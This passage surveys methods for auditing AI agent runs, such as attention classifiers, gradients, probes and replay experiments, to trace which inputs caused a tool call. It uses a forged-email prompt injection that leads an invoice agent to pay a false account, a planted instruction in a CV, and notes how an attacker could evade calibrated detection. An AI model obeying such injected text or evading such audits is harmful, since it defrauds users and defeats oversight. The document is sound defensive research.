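If u is −1 in the recorded run, the weight is about two billionths, but if u had been +1, it would have been almost 1 and the output would have changed. This resembles the implicit flow in Denning's example, where a variable affects the result even though the program skips the branch it controls.

The model's attention to the input was never that weak for a real link in their data. For Qwen3-8B, at least 11 attention heads gave a weight of 0.01 or more to the input in each of the 11,746 real links. But a reader could identify all of these links from the text of the call, so we can infer little from this figure about influences that leave no visible sign.

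A model can read an input without using it, so the classifier can count heavy reading by some heads as evidence against a link. To test whether this mattered, the researchers forced every weight in the classifier to be positive or zero, which reduced its *AUROC* from 96.5 to about 92 per cent. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen real link gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

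This flexibility means the theorem no longer guarantees the classifier's decisions. Xu and colleagues checked all their mathematical results with the proof assistant Lean, but those proofs don't show that a particular score is right. Any limit on how often Sightline misses a link has to be established statistically.

### Setting a limit on misses

Sightline sets its threshold by *conformal calibration*, which uses examples with known answers to limit the rate of one kind of error. Suppose an auditor has n groups of labelled calls and is willing to miss a share α of the real links. The auditor draws one real link at random from each group, scores all n links and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

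k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. With 1,000 groups and α = 1 per cent, k is 10, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest score.

If a new real link comes from the same kind of calls as the other 1,000, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,001. The probability that it falls below the threshold is therefore at most 10/1,001, or just under 1 per cent.

This argument works for any way of scoring links. Even random scores would satisfy the 1 per cent limit on misses, but they would remove only about 1 per cent of the false links. A good classifier can remove many more within the same limit.

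The method needs at least 99 groups for a limit of 1 per cent and at least 19 for a limit of 5 per cent. With fewer, k is zero and Sightline drops nothing. The groups should be separate from one another, because calls made from the same template tend to go wrong together. Xu and colleagues treated each software repository and its copies as one group. A company that runs one agent may find it hard to assemble 99 groups that are equally separate.

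The limit is also an average, so it does not mean that any particular dropped link has a 1 per cent chance of being real. Misses also add up over a long run. In one analysis, Sightline was set to miss 5 per cent of real links overall, but it missed 10 per cent in the fifth of cases where the model was most confident of its output. Calibrating each fifth separately fixed this.

The guarantee assumes that new calls resemble the calibration calls, and an attacker who writes an email specifically to escape detection breaks that assumption.

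### Why gradients vanish when the model is confident

Instead of measuring attention, an auditor could make a tiny change to the numbers that represent an input and see how much the probability of the recorded output changes. This sensitivity is called the *gradient*. If u stands for those numbers and p is the probability that the model gave to the token it produced, then

‖∇ᵤ log p‖ ≤ √2 (1 − p) ‖J‖,

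where J describes how the model's raw scores for the next token respond to u. If p is 0.97, the factor 1 − p is 0.03, and if p is 0.9999, it is 0.0001. The word "approved" might be what makes the agent almost certain to pay, but a tiny change to its representation leaves the agent almost as certain as before. The gradient can therefore be close to zero for the input that determined the outcome. Such confidence is common. In a fifth of Qwen3-8B's outputs, the model left less than 1 per cent of the probability to other tokens.

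Geometric Information Flow, the method proposed in *GIF*, has the same difficulty in a more elaborate form. It considers what would happen if random noise of variance τ were added to the representation of one part of the prompt, and asks how much information the next token would carry about that noise. The exact amount is too hard to compute for a large model, so the method uses

G = ½ log det(I + τM), with M = JᵀFJ and F = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

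Here p is the list of probabilities for all possible next tokens. The *GIF* paper proves that, as τ shrinks, G does not underestimate the true information I by more than an error that shrinks faster than τ:

I ≤ G + o(τ).

In the paper's example, an agent screens job applicants, and one CV contains a planted instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. The method attributes 82 bits to the planted instruction, 27 to the real hiring criteria and 16 to the rest of the context, and so correctly identifies the text that determined the recommendation.

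When the model gives nearly all the probability to one token, however, every entry in F approaches zero, and G does too unless J grows to compensate. The theorem still holds because a small amount of noise would have little effect. But an auditor wants to know whether the payment depended on the status being "approved" rather than "suspended", and adding a small amount of noise cannot show that.

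### Why removing one copy shows nothing

Removing an input altogether avoids part of this problem because it is a large change. The simplest version deletes one input and measures how much less likely the recorded output becomes. ContextCite, a method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, deletes random combinations of inputs and fits a linear model to estimate how much each input contributed. Xu and colleagues used 32 random deletions in their version. Another variant replaces the input with a plausible alternative written by a language model.

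Removing one input at a time fails when two inputs contain the same information. In the genuine invoice run, either copy of 7731 may be enough for the model to produce the number, so only a test that removes both shows that the number came from somewhere in the context. ContextCite's random combinations sometimes remove both copies, but the linear model it fits cannot properly represent a case where either copy is enough.

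Attention persists in both situations. The heads can attend to both copies of 7731, and the amount of attention doesn't depend on how confident the final prediction is.

### Earlier methods based on attention

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses attention in a defence that operates while the agent is running. Before each model step, a screener selects the parts of the history that the next call needs. RTBAS combines the labels of those parts and hides from the model anything with a label more restrictive than the combined one. If a policy forbids the resulting call, RTBAS asks the user to approve it.

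A screener's mistake can therefore deprive the agent of something it needs or cause an unnecessary question. Zhong and colleagues argue that such a mistake cannot compromise security, because hidden text cannot affect the call. But as with regenerating a response from fewer messages, the choice of what to hide still depends on the whole history, and hiding text comes too late for a finished run.

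One screener asks a language model which parts of the text are relevant. The other runs a small open model over the text, weights its attention by the gradient, and gives statistics for each part to a small neural network. That network was trained on 40 cases from AgentDojo and was right for 81 per cent of the test examples.

The researchers also wrote 37 tasks involving private data and checked how often each screener identified exactly the right categories of data behind a tool call. The language model was right for 70 per cent of calls and the attention screener for 57 per cent. Assuming that every call reveals every secret was right for 56.7 per cent, so the attention screener was barely better at finding the exact categories. It did reduce unnecessary requests for approval from 30 to 16 per cent, but the language model reduced them to 8 per cent.

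Two other methods use attention to attribute a model's output to parts of its context. AttnTrace averages the highest attention scores for each input over random samples of the context. AT2 learns how much weight to give each attention head by predicting how removing an input would change the output.

### How the methods compare

Xu and colleagues tested Sightline against all these methods on the 2,103 repository families in which they had found 12 to 14 per cent of inputs unused. None of this code was in Sightline's training data. Four small open models each produced 4,918 input-output pairs.

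The table gives the range of results across the four models, all in per cent. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for real links and one for inputs that were not used. Conservative merging has a macro-F1 of about 47. "False links removed" is measured at a threshold calibrated to miss 1 per cent of real links.

| Method | Macro-F1 | False links removed | AUROC, duplicated content | AUROC, most confident fifth |
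|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline | 81.1–86.7 | 43.9–65.6 | 99.0–100.0 | 90.9–96.0 |
| Replace one input | 78.7–80.5 | 15.0–22.2 | 88.3–91.8 | 87.3–90.1 |
| Remove one input | 75.2–78.8 | 13.2–18.9 | 54.0–68.8 | 84.2–88.9 |
| ContextCite | 76.6–79.1 | 14.6–18.8 | 64.9–90.4 | 89.4–90.2 |
| RTBAS, attention screener | 72.9–74.1 | 14.7–29.4 | 84.2–98.7 | 82.8–88.5 |
| AT2 | 71.3–75.9 | 1.1–37.7 | 88.2–99.6 | 87.9–89.4 |
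| AttnTrace | 65.2–70.3 | 21.8–26.8 | 70.6–95.9 | 78.6–86.3 |
| Geometric Information Flow | 59.6–67.8 | 0.6–12.1 | 62.6–73.7 | 62.5–75.3 |

Sightline had the highest Macro-F1 on every model, although on the hybrid model its lead over ContextCite and over replacement was not statistically significant. Its advantage is larger in the second column. If a method gives even a few real links very low scores, the threshold must be very low to keep them, and hardly any false links fall below it. When the researchers calibrated Sightline on a different collection of code, it still missed about 1 per cent of real links and removed 43.8 to 60.1 per cent of the false ones.

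Xu and colleagues tested whether Sightline did better only because it had learned from the same kind of labels that the test used. They trained a similar classifier for each of the other methods on the same labels, and all of them still scored 3 to 24 points below Sightline. They also planted unique values in the prompts, because a value that appears word for word in the output proves a link without anyone's judgement. Sightline found all 476 such links, whereas, depending on the model, AttnTrace found 34 to 76 per cent and the RTBAS screener found 42 to 77 per cent.

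The *GIF* paper reports much better results for its own method, including almost perfect recall and better performance than RTBAS. Part of the difference may come from the tests, which looked for attacks and leaks of private data in agent benchmarks, and recall does not count false alarms. The method is also meant to pass its findings to a second model, which makes the final decision. With that second model, it matched GPT-5.5 acting as a judge, at up to 81 times lower cost.

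Xu and colleagues reimplemented all the competing methods, so their figures may understate how well those methods can perform. In both papers, the researchers' own method came first, so an independent comparison would be more convincing than either paper's.

### Which copy of the account number?

The near-perfect results on duplicated content don't solve the problem of account 7731, because Sightline didn't have to identify which copy the model had used. The researchers added two more copies of a value to the prompt, along with an unrelated piece of text, and Sightline succeeded if it scored the original copy higher than the unrelated text.

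The definition of reach doesn't distinguish the copies either, so a correct answer under it includes both. That is better than removing one copy at a time, which wrongly suggests that neither mattered. But it would still put the email's label on the genuine payment.

An auditor could compare how strongly the heads attend to each copy. If the heads that usually copy digits attended almost entirely to the vendor record, that would be some evidence that the model used that copy. But strong attention to a copy doesn't prove that the model used it, and these tests don't show how reliable such a comparison would be.

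### Tests on an agent

Xu and colleagues' test on an agent is more relevant to auditing because an agent's context probably holds more unused material than a program's prompt. The agent ran on Qwen3-8B and faced attacks from AgentDojo. The researchers used 120 turns with 517 pairs of an input and a tool call, and calibrated each method to miss at most 5 per cent of real links.

Sightline removed 50 per cent of the label creep that conservative merging would have caused. AttnTrace removed 38 per cent, and none of the others removed more than 16 per cent. In a simulation, a policy of blocking any call that has side effects and carries an untrusted label would have blocked all 34 calls that carried out an attack. This is encouraging, but with so few attacks, the true rate at which such calls get through could still be as high as about 8 per cent.

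The task was harder than the one with ordinary programs. Sightline's AUROC was 84.7 per cent, compared with 93.4 to 96.8 per cent in the main test. Half of the unnecessary labels also remained, so an agent using Sightline would still have many legitimate calls blocked. For the invoice agent, removing the email's label from the vendor lookup in S2 would help most.

### What the labels and stand-in models measure

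Sightline learns to reproduce judgements made by reading the text of the call. As with PRISM, three language models labelled every link, but for Sightline they then discussed their disagreements. Their agreement before the discussion was 0.76, on the same scale as for PRISM. Two of the researchers also labelled a sample of 200 pairs, on which agreement among all five labellers was 0.74. The labels are therefore reasonably consistent, but nobody established what had caused each output.

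A language model again inferred the input values from the code, because collecting real ones would have meant running thousands of programs with their passwords, services and users. Three of the researchers judged 95 of 100 such values plausible. When other models proposed the values, the label stayed the same for at least 96 per cent of the pairs.

Providers of closed models don't reveal attention weights, but an open model can stand in for a closed one by processing the same recorded text. Xu and colleagues tested this with four models, having each one read the calls of the other three. Using another model's attention instead of the original model's changed macro-F1 by between −4.2 and +3.2 points. All four are small open models, so the test does not show how well the method would work for a large commercial model.

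This result is convenient for an auditor, but if another model's attention is about as informative as the original's, most of Sightline's signal probably comes from the relation between the input and output texts rather than from the internals of the model that made the call. The labels also come from reading those texts, so Sightline can be a fast, calibrated substitute for a language model that reads the trace, taking 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call. It provides much weaker evidence when two explanations fit the text equally well.

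Written reasoning could make the links harder to follow. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning mode, but many agents reason at length before a call. An agent might copy the account number from the email into its reasoning, then from the reasoning into the payment. Sightline measures only direct links to the output, so it could find a strong link from the reasoning to the payment and a weak one from the email. Even without reasoning, the direct route in Qwen3-8B accounted for a median of only 71 per cent of the effect of removing an input.

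An auditor could analyse the reasoning as a separate output, tracing which inputs it depends on and then how the later output depends on it. This requires the text of the reasoning, which Codex, for example, encrypts in its traces. Without that text, a stand-in model would be missing part of what the original model had read.

### Dependencies that a probe can read

Besides examining attention weights, researchers can train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that looks for particular information in a model's activations. In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) used one to test whether an agent's activations reveal which tool calls depend on each other.

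The researchers ran Qwen3-32B as a customer-service agent for a simulated shop and recorded its activations at the end of each tool call. For each pair of calls, the probe received both sets of activations and predicted whether the calls were linked. The researchers counted two calls as linked if at least four consecutive characters of the earlier call's result appeared in the later call's arguments. By that rule, S3 in the invoice run depends on both S1 and S2, because 7731 appears in both of their results and in S3's arguments.

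The probe achieved an AUROC of 86.9 per cent on 1,129 pairs from 105 runs, always predicting for runs that it had not seen in training. Some of this comes from the regular order of customer-service tasks, where an agent usually finds the customer, then the order, and then changes the order. Sun and Kazakov therefore compared the probe with several alternatives:

| What the classifier could use | AUROC |
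|---|---|
| Activations of Qwen3-32B | 86.9% |
| Shared wording, tool names and order of the calls | 83.0% |
| Tool names and order of the calls | 82.3% |
| Order of the calls only | 79.2% |
| Activations of an untrained copy of the model, and order | 73.8% |
| Activations of Qwen3-32B, with shuffled labels | at most 56.5% in 500 trials |

The activations contain more information about the links than the order of the calls does, but the gain over simple features of the text is only about 4 points. Under a stricter definition, which required one call to return an identifier and the other to use it in a matching field, the gain over the order alone rose from 8 to 29 points. The method also worked on Llama-3.3-70B and on other benchmarks. On one of these benchmarks, where the model wrote its whole plan at once, the activations gave no information beyond the order of the calls about indirect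 links, which run through one or more calls in between.

Sun and Kazakov also tested whether the probe was merely recognising repeated values. When they replaced an identifier in a tool result with another, the probe's predicted links hardly changed. When they emptied the result, so that the agent had to change its plan, the predictions changed substantially. They conclude that the probe follows the pattern of links more than the values passed along them. The replacement test is weak evidence because only 32 of the 120 replacements affected a value that a later call needed, but a second benchmark showed the same contrast.

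The definition of a link is a more serious limitation for auditing. A simple text search can already find four matching characters. Sun and Kazakov acknowledge that their definitions leave out transformed values and cases where one result merely caused another call. The probe has therefore not been shown to detect the influence of "approved" on the payment, and auditors most need internal evidence for links of this kind.

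Information can also be present in a model's activations without affecting what the model does. To test for this, the researchers used *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run into another. They took 80 pairs of runs that began with the same sequence of tools but differed in one link. In one run of each pair, they replaced the activations at the earlier call with those from the other run, let the change pass through the rest of the model, and then applied the probe at a later call they had not altered.

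After a patch in one of the last layers, the probe's prediction moved slightly towards the other run in 87.5 per cent of the pairs, so the information travelled forward through the model. After a patch in a middle layer, the average prediction moved away from the other run. The agent did not choose a different next tool in any of the pairs, and the same was true of Llama-3.3-70B.

The patch may have been too small to change the agent's choice, since it altered one layer at one call and left the original text in the context. Or the model may represent the links without using that representation to choose its tools. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, so a positive result from the probe does not show that the earlier call caused the later one.

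## Can rerunning the agent show that one step caused another?

Replay tests a suspected dependency more directly than a probe does. The auditor changes the result of one step, lets the agent continue and checks whether the later step still happens. The auditor needs only the recorded context and the ability to query the same model, not access to its weights.

### Comparing two sets of reruns

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the status "approved" in S2 led to the payment in S3. They blank out the status, leave the account number unchanged, and have the model generate its next call. A single rerun without a payment request proves little, because the model's output varies and might sometimes omit the request even with the status in place. The auditor therefore needs two sets of reruns, one with S2 unchanged and one with the status blank.

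Say the agent pays in 14 of 20 reruns with S2 unchanged and in 5 of 20 with it changed. (The figures are invented, and this agent is more erratic than the one imagined earlier.) The rates are p = 0.70 and q = 0.25, a difference of 0.45. With n reruns in each set, the usual 95 per cent interval for the difference is

(p − q) ± 1.96 √( p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n ).

This gives 0.45 ± 0.28, or roughly 0.17 to 0.73. The interval excludes zero, so the status very probably affects the payment, but the effect could be modest or very large.

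Smaller differences need far more reruns. For an 80 per cent chance of an interval that excludes zero, each set needs about

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

reruns. If the agent pays in 70 per cent of unchanged reruns, the numbers are:

| Drop in the payment rate | Reruns needed in each set |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 354 |
| 0.05 | 1,374 |

Detecting a difference of 0.1 therefore takes about 700 reruns in total. With only 20 reruns in each set, the auditor would detect the difference about one time in ten, and might wrongly conclude that S2 was irrelevant.

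As with single-call checks, the more steps an auditor tests, the more false alarms there will be. At the 95 per cent level, about one in 20 steps that have no influence will appear to have some. A stricter level requires even more reruns.

### What to change and what to hold fixed

The replacement determines what the experiment tests. Blanking the status tests whether the agent needed the approval, while changing it to "suspended" tests whether the agent would have obeyed a refusal. The auditor also has to decide whether any payment to Orchard counts as the same later step, or only a payment of 4,200 to account 7731.

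An edit may also affect the model for reasons unrelated to the content, such as a change in the context's length. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced a chatbot's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write its final answer again. Because this also shortened the context, they ran a second version in which they repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original. On 264 conversations, the average score rose by 0.069 with short replacements and by 0.068 with long ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the shorter context didn't explain the improvement.

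The auditor also has to decide how much to rerun. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes replaying a single decision, keeping everything before it fixed and changing only the model's view of the context, because a full rerun may diverge for unrelated reasons. This suits the link from S2 to S3 because the model only has to request the payment, and the auditor can record the request without executing it.

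Links between steps further apart are harder to test. To find out whether the email in S1 affected the payment, the auditor could change the email but keep the recorded vendor lookup from S2. This measures the email's *direct effect*. If the agent instead repeats the lookup after the change, the comparison measures the *total effect*, which also includes any influence through S2.

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) warn that editing only the agent's history can create an impossible situation if the original step also changed the agent's environment. For example, an auditor might change the note's text in the context after S5 but not in the note store. If the agent then read the note again, it would see the original text. To measure the total effect of S4, the auditor has to restart before S4 and let the change affect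 both the store and the context.

### Starting from the right state

A replay is informative only if the restored agent and its surroundings match the originals. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on 24 states from simulated tasks in which tools sometimes fail at random. A fixed program chose the actions, so a language model couldn't cause any differences.

The researchers saved each state, restored five copies of it and let them continue. The copies agreed with one another for all 24 states. But they differed from the original run for 9 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and for 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved states had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which calls failed. Once the researchers restored that position as well, every copy matched the original.

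An auditor would have missed the fault by comparing only the copies with one another, or by looking only at the final result of the task, which never differed. The auditor should therefore first rerun the agent unchanged and compare the rerun with the original trace. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no reported figure for how often the two match in any of the replay methods they reviewed. If the model runs on someone else's server, an exact match may be impossible, and the auditor then has to compare the two distributions of outcomes.

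### Letting the agent decide again

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats a run as a *structural causal model*, a list of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from earlier variables and chance. The variables are the context before each step, the agent's action, the tool's result and a score for the final outcome. The language model supplies the rule for the actions, and the tools supply the rules for the results. An *intervention* sets one variable by hand and leaves the other variables' rules unchanged.

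Shah's software can force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to another model from a given step onwards. It can also *resample* a step by running the same model again on the same context. To look for the cause of a bad outcome, it resamples each step many times and measures how often the outcome recurs.

When an auditor resamples a step, everything after it also runs again. Suppose the agent with the forged email decides to look up the vendor, then decides to pay account 7731, and finally writes the note. In 40 per cent of runs, it notices the conflicting account numbers and refuses to pay. If the auditor resamples the decision to pay, the false payment recurs in 60 per cent of reruns. Resampling the lookup also gives 60 per cent, because the agent then makes the payment decision again, so the lookup wrongly appears to matter as much as the decision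 to pay.

Shah solves this by selecting the *point of commitment*, the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In this example, resampling the note changes nothing because the payment has already gone out, so the rule correctly selects the decision to pay.

The rule finds the last point at which a new decision might have prevented the failure, which may come well after the original mistake. Resampling can also miss a dependency. If the agent paid the forged account every time, no resampled step would change the outcome, although replacing the email would. Replacing results is therefore the better test for dependencies between tool steps.

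### Sharing responsibility between steps

Examining one step at a time works poorly when two decisions cause a failure only together. Shah illustrates this with a simple artificial model in which the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong. The paper's figures correspond to a 30 per cent chance that each step goes wrong when resampled. The probability of failure then depends on which of the original bad decisions the auditor keeps:

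| Decisions kept | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.09 |
| the first only | 0.30 |
| the second only | 0.30 |
| both | 1.00 |

Keeping both decisions raises the probability of failure by 0.91 in total. Adding up the effects of resampling each step separately overstates this. Resampling the first step also reruns the second, so the probability of failure falls from 1 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Resampling only the second step gives an effect of 0.70, which brings the sum to 1.61.

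The *Shapley value* divides the total without counting any of it twice. It averages how much keeping a decision adds to the probability of failure, over every order in which the auditor could add the decisions. For the first decision, that is

½ [(0.30 − 0.09) + (1.00 − 0.30)] = 0.455.

The second also gets 0.455, so the two values add up to 0.91. The number of combinations doubles with each added step and exceeds a million at 20 steps, so Shah estimates the values from a random sample of orders.

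In the test, the software estimated values of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two decisions and about zero for an irrelevant third one. In another artificial model, it correctly identified the middle of three steps as decisive. Shah had built the causes into both models, so the right answers were known in advance. The tests show that the calculations work, but they don't measure how often the method finds the cause of a real agent's failure. Shah also demonstrated the method on a support agent, but its tools were simulated.

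### Testing a repair

Other researchers start from a failed run and look for a change that makes it succeed. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose three corrected versions of each step. Their software substitutes each version and works out what would follow. If any version makes the run succeed, the step counts as responsible for the failure. The software then chooses the successful version with the smallest edit, judged by how many tokens remain the same in the same positions.

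In the forged invoice run, the smallest repair might be to change account 7731 to 2286 in S3. That would fix the payment, but CausalFlow would then attribute the failure to S3, although the false number came from the email in S1. A successful repair shows where a change could have prevented the failure, which may not be where the error began.

CausalFlow found repairs for 555 of 1,299 failures (43 per cent) across four collections of problems in mathematics, programming, web research and medical browsing. According to the main text, the software executed the repaired run only for the programming problems, which account for 201 of the 555 repairs, and a language model predicted the outcome for the rest. According to one appendix, the software executed the repaired runs for the mathematics problems too. The paper lists 947 programming problems but reports 523 passes and 488 failures, which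 total 1,011.

The model that proposed corrections could see the right answer but was told not to use it directly. When the researchers withheld the answer, the share of successful corrections fell by 21 percentage points for web research and 6 for medical browsing, but didn't fall for the other two collections. So some corrections may have supplied missing information instead of fixing a faulty step. The paper also has no independent record of the true causes. It counts a step as correctly identified if some replacement reverses the outcome, which is the same criterion used to select the step.

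CausalFlow doesn't compare its repairs with unchanged reruns either. This matters little for a fixed program, but an agent that uses a language model to continue may succeed on a second attempt by luck. If 7 per cent of unchanged reruns succeeded, at least one of three reruns would succeed in about 20 per cent of cases (1 − 0.93³).

*ReplayRCA*, by Canale and Soulis (2026), presents a benchmark that tests whether a model can read a failed run and choose one replacement action that makes it succeed. The software restores the simulated environment, checks that every observation matches the recorded one, and makes the replacement. The original agent then continues five times. As a placebo, the software also repeats the agent's own action at the same step and lets the agent continue five times. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

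The runs took place in a simulated online retailer and averaged 66 steps. On 62 failures, the highest-scoring of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points more than the placebo did. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Five of the 62 failures were not fixed by any model.

Many failures were too unstable for this kind of test. Of the 124 clean failures the researchers started with, only 78 recurred in at least one of two further attempts. They dropped another 16 because the agent succeeded too often when it simply continued from the restored state. The result therefore applies to the half of the failures that an agent repeats fairly reliably.

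### Deleting a step or hiding an identifier

Some replays need no new decisions from the model. In *TrajEvolve*, a method for training agents, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) take a successful run, delete one step and try to carry out the remaining recorded actions. They call the later actions that can no longer be executed the *dependent steps* of the deleted one:

D(t) = { j > t : action j is impossible without step t }.

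In the invoice run, deleting S4 would leave no note for S5 to read, so S5 depends on S4. The software then removes the step and its dependent steps and runs the rest. If the task still succeeds, all the removed steps were redundant.

But failure doesn't prove that the deleted step was necessary. In one of the paper's examples, an agent opens a cabinet, walks to the bathroom, returns to the cabinet and takes out some clothes. The whole detour was unnecessary, but deleting only the return leaves the agent in the bathroom, unable to reach the clothes.

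This procedure takes little compute and needs no statistics when the environment always responds in the same way. It finds dependencies through storage and other physical preconditions, but it can't find the payment's implicit dependency on "approved", because the payment software will execute the recorded call whether or not anyone has looked up the vendor. It also skips steps that only gather information, which would include S1, S2 and S5, and counts them as necessary by default.

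Wen and colleagues used the results to train agents for simulated household tasks and online shopping. The agents improved, which suggests that the judgements are useful on average but doesn't show that each one is correct.

An auditor can also hide one kind of information across many runs. *Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that uses the results of five biological analysis tools to predict whether an immune-cell receptor binds to a fragment of protein. It scored an AUROC of 81.4 per cent on 4,898 test examples, while a model without tool results scored 49.3 per cent, about the same as guessing. This looked like evidence that the model was using the biological information in those results.

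To locate the source of the signal, the researchers first trained a simple text classifier on each tool's results separately. The third tool stood out, with an AUROC of 63.7 per cent. The useful text was part of a file name that contained the protein structure's identifier. The identifier's first two digits alone predicted the answer with an AUROC of 69.7 per cent. A classifier trained on all five tools' results together missed the pattern (AUROC 48.8 per cent), probably because the other text diluted it.

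This showed that the shortcut existed, but not that the model used it. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced every structure identifier with a placeholder and ran the same model again:

| What the researchers hid | AUROC |
|---|---|
| nothing | 81.4% |
| structure identifiers | 49.7% |
| protein fragment | 81.5% |
| headings, tags and field names | 51.9% |

The model was apparently relying on file names. Hiding the identifiers removed its advantage, but hiding the protein fragment, which should matter for the biology, made no difference.

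The last row complicates this conclusion, because hiding only formatting had nearly the same effect. A large drop can mean that an edit made the prompt unfamiliar to the model. But the formatting test made about 3.6 million replacements, compared with 51,000 for the identifiers and 64,000 for the protein fragments. The protein test made slightly more replacements than the identifier test and caused no drop, so the amount of editing alone is unlikely to explain the identifier result.

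The experiment covered one benchmark and one small model. It found dependence across thousands of examples, so it can't show whether the identifier determined a particular prediction. Liu and colleagues ran each example through five tools in a fixed order, but most agents choose their own calls.

### Reading the trace instead of rerunning the agent

Having a language model read a failed run and name the decisive step takes less computation than rerunning the agent. *Who&When*, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, made this a standard task. *DeFA* (2026) describes the benchmark as 184 human-labelled failed runs of multi-agent systems. According to Bonagiri and colleagues, the best models at the time identified the exact step in only 14.2 per cent of cases.

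Newer models do better but are still wrong most of the time. In *DeFA*'s tests, a model that examined the trace one step at a time found the labelled step in 22 to 27 per cent of the Who&When runs. It came within three steps in about 60 per cent, which could save a human auditor some reading. *ReCast* (2026) reports 11 to 32 per cent for the same approach on Who&When and another benchmark, with models including GPT-5.6 Luna.

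The system in *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) first looks for steps that conflict with a passage that can be quoted from the instructions or the trace. It then checks whether the agent later corrected each error and whether the error had lasting consequences, and a language model chooses among the remaining errors. This filtering is useful because most errors don't cause the failure. In a sample of 50 failed runs, annotators found an average of 7.6 errors per run, and the agent later repaired 62 per cent of those that weren't decisive.

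The table compares TrajDebug with the best result from seven language models that read the whole trace directly:

| Failed runs | Average steps | Best direct reading | TrajDebug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, generated systems | 8.7 | 46.8% | 48.4% |
| Customer service (τ²-Bench) | 29.3 | 52.5% | 52.8% |
| Who&When, hand-built systems | 51.6 | 27.6% | 22.4% |
| Programming (SWE-Bench Pro) | 119.7 | 17.4% | 24.4% |
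| Average of all seven collections | 50.0 | 31.3% | 34.1% |

TrajDebug had the highest average. Direct reading with the same underlying model scored 25.7 per cent, so the stages helped more than it appears from the table. Accuracy generally fell as runs got longer.

These scores measure agreement with annotators who also read the traces. Qi and colleagues define the critical step as the earliest decisive error, meaning the first error whose correction would have led to success if the rest of the run had unfolded correctly. But nobody corrected these errors and reran the agent to check the labels. Three annotators agreed closely on the customer-service runs (0.91, corrected for chance) and less closely on the programming runs (0.67).

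Shortcuts also score well on some benchmarks. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that simple predictors that never compare one step with another could match or beat GPT-4.1. Canale and Soulis cite work by Naagarajan and Streif in which always naming the last step was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time on existing test suites. But when Canale and Soulis scored by replay, forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points.

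The two approaches work well together. A model can read the trace and suggest a few suspicious steps, and the auditor can test those with reruns. An incorrect suggestion wastes some computing time but doesn't become a finding. But any dependency the model doesn't suggest remains untested.

### Actions that cannot be repeated

An auditor can't replay the invoice agent 40 times with the real `pay` tool, because each run could pay Orchard again. Shah doesn't cover real tools with side effects, and the other replays described here use simulated environments or computations that are safe to repeat. Based on the table of tool summaries, replays of the invoice agent can use the real `lookup_vendor` and a copy of the note store, but they need simulated versions of `pay` and `send_report`.

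Even a tool that only reads data can distort a rerun, because the data may have changed since the original run. Returning the recorded result avoids this only as long as the agent makes the same calls. If the vendor's status is blank, the agent might email Orchard or search for another record, and the trace contains no reply to either action. A language model could invent a reply, but the outcome would then depend partly on that reply.

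In a second experiment, Li and colleagues chose 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. They replaced one of the model's replies at a time with "Acknowledged" and had the model write all its later replies again, using the user's original messages even though the conversation had changed. In 64 per cent of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result, although 58 per cent of the replacements made no difference.

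A real user might have responded differently to the new replies, so Li and colleagues limit their conclusions to what happens with the recorded messages. The same limit applies to an auditor who reuses recorded tool results, and it becomes more serious as the rerun moves further from the original. Discarding reruns that make an unrecorded call may bias the comparison, because a change that matters is especially likely to produce new calls.

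### Two sufficient causes

Rerunning the agent with one copy of account 7731 removed has the same problem as the earlier removal tests, because the other copy may be enough to produce the same result. A Shapley calculation would give each copy half of the responsibility, but only because the copies are interchangeable. It wouldn't show which one the agent read.

The auditor can learn more by making the copies differ. They could leave 7731 in the email, change the vendor record to 2286 and see which account the agent pays. If it pays 2286 in 19 of 20 reruns, it usually follows the vendor record when the two conflict. This helps the auditor judge the risk of a forged email. But the original run contained no conflict, and an agent that notices one may check more carefully than usual. The result is therefore evidence, but not proof, that the original number came from the vendor record.

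### The agent's tendency and the original run

Reruns measure what the agent tends to do, but an auditor may want to know why it made one particular payment. In the invented figures for the status, about 70 of 100 runs with the status "approved" would include a payment, compared with about 25 of 100 with a blank status. That difference would show that the status affects how often the agent pays, but not whether the agent would have made this particular payment with a blank status.

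Suppose each run could happen twice with the same random choices, once with each version of S2. If the 25 runs that pay without the status are all among the 70 that pay with it, the status was necessary for the other 45 of those 70 payments, or 64 per cent. If those 25 are instead all among the 30 runs that don't pay when the status is "approved", the status was necessary for all 70 payments. The agent would be behaving perversely in those 25 runs, by paying only when the status is missing, but the two payment rates don't rule this out.

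So even if the auditor knew both rates exactly, the probability that the original payment depended on the status could be anywhere from 64 to 100 per cent. With only 20 reruns in each set, the rates are also uncertain, which widens the range. Using the same random numbers in both versions could narrow it, but the auditor would need to control the software that runs the model. Shah points out that the random choices are also hard to match once the two contexts have diverged.

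## How can a run of thousands of steps be audited?

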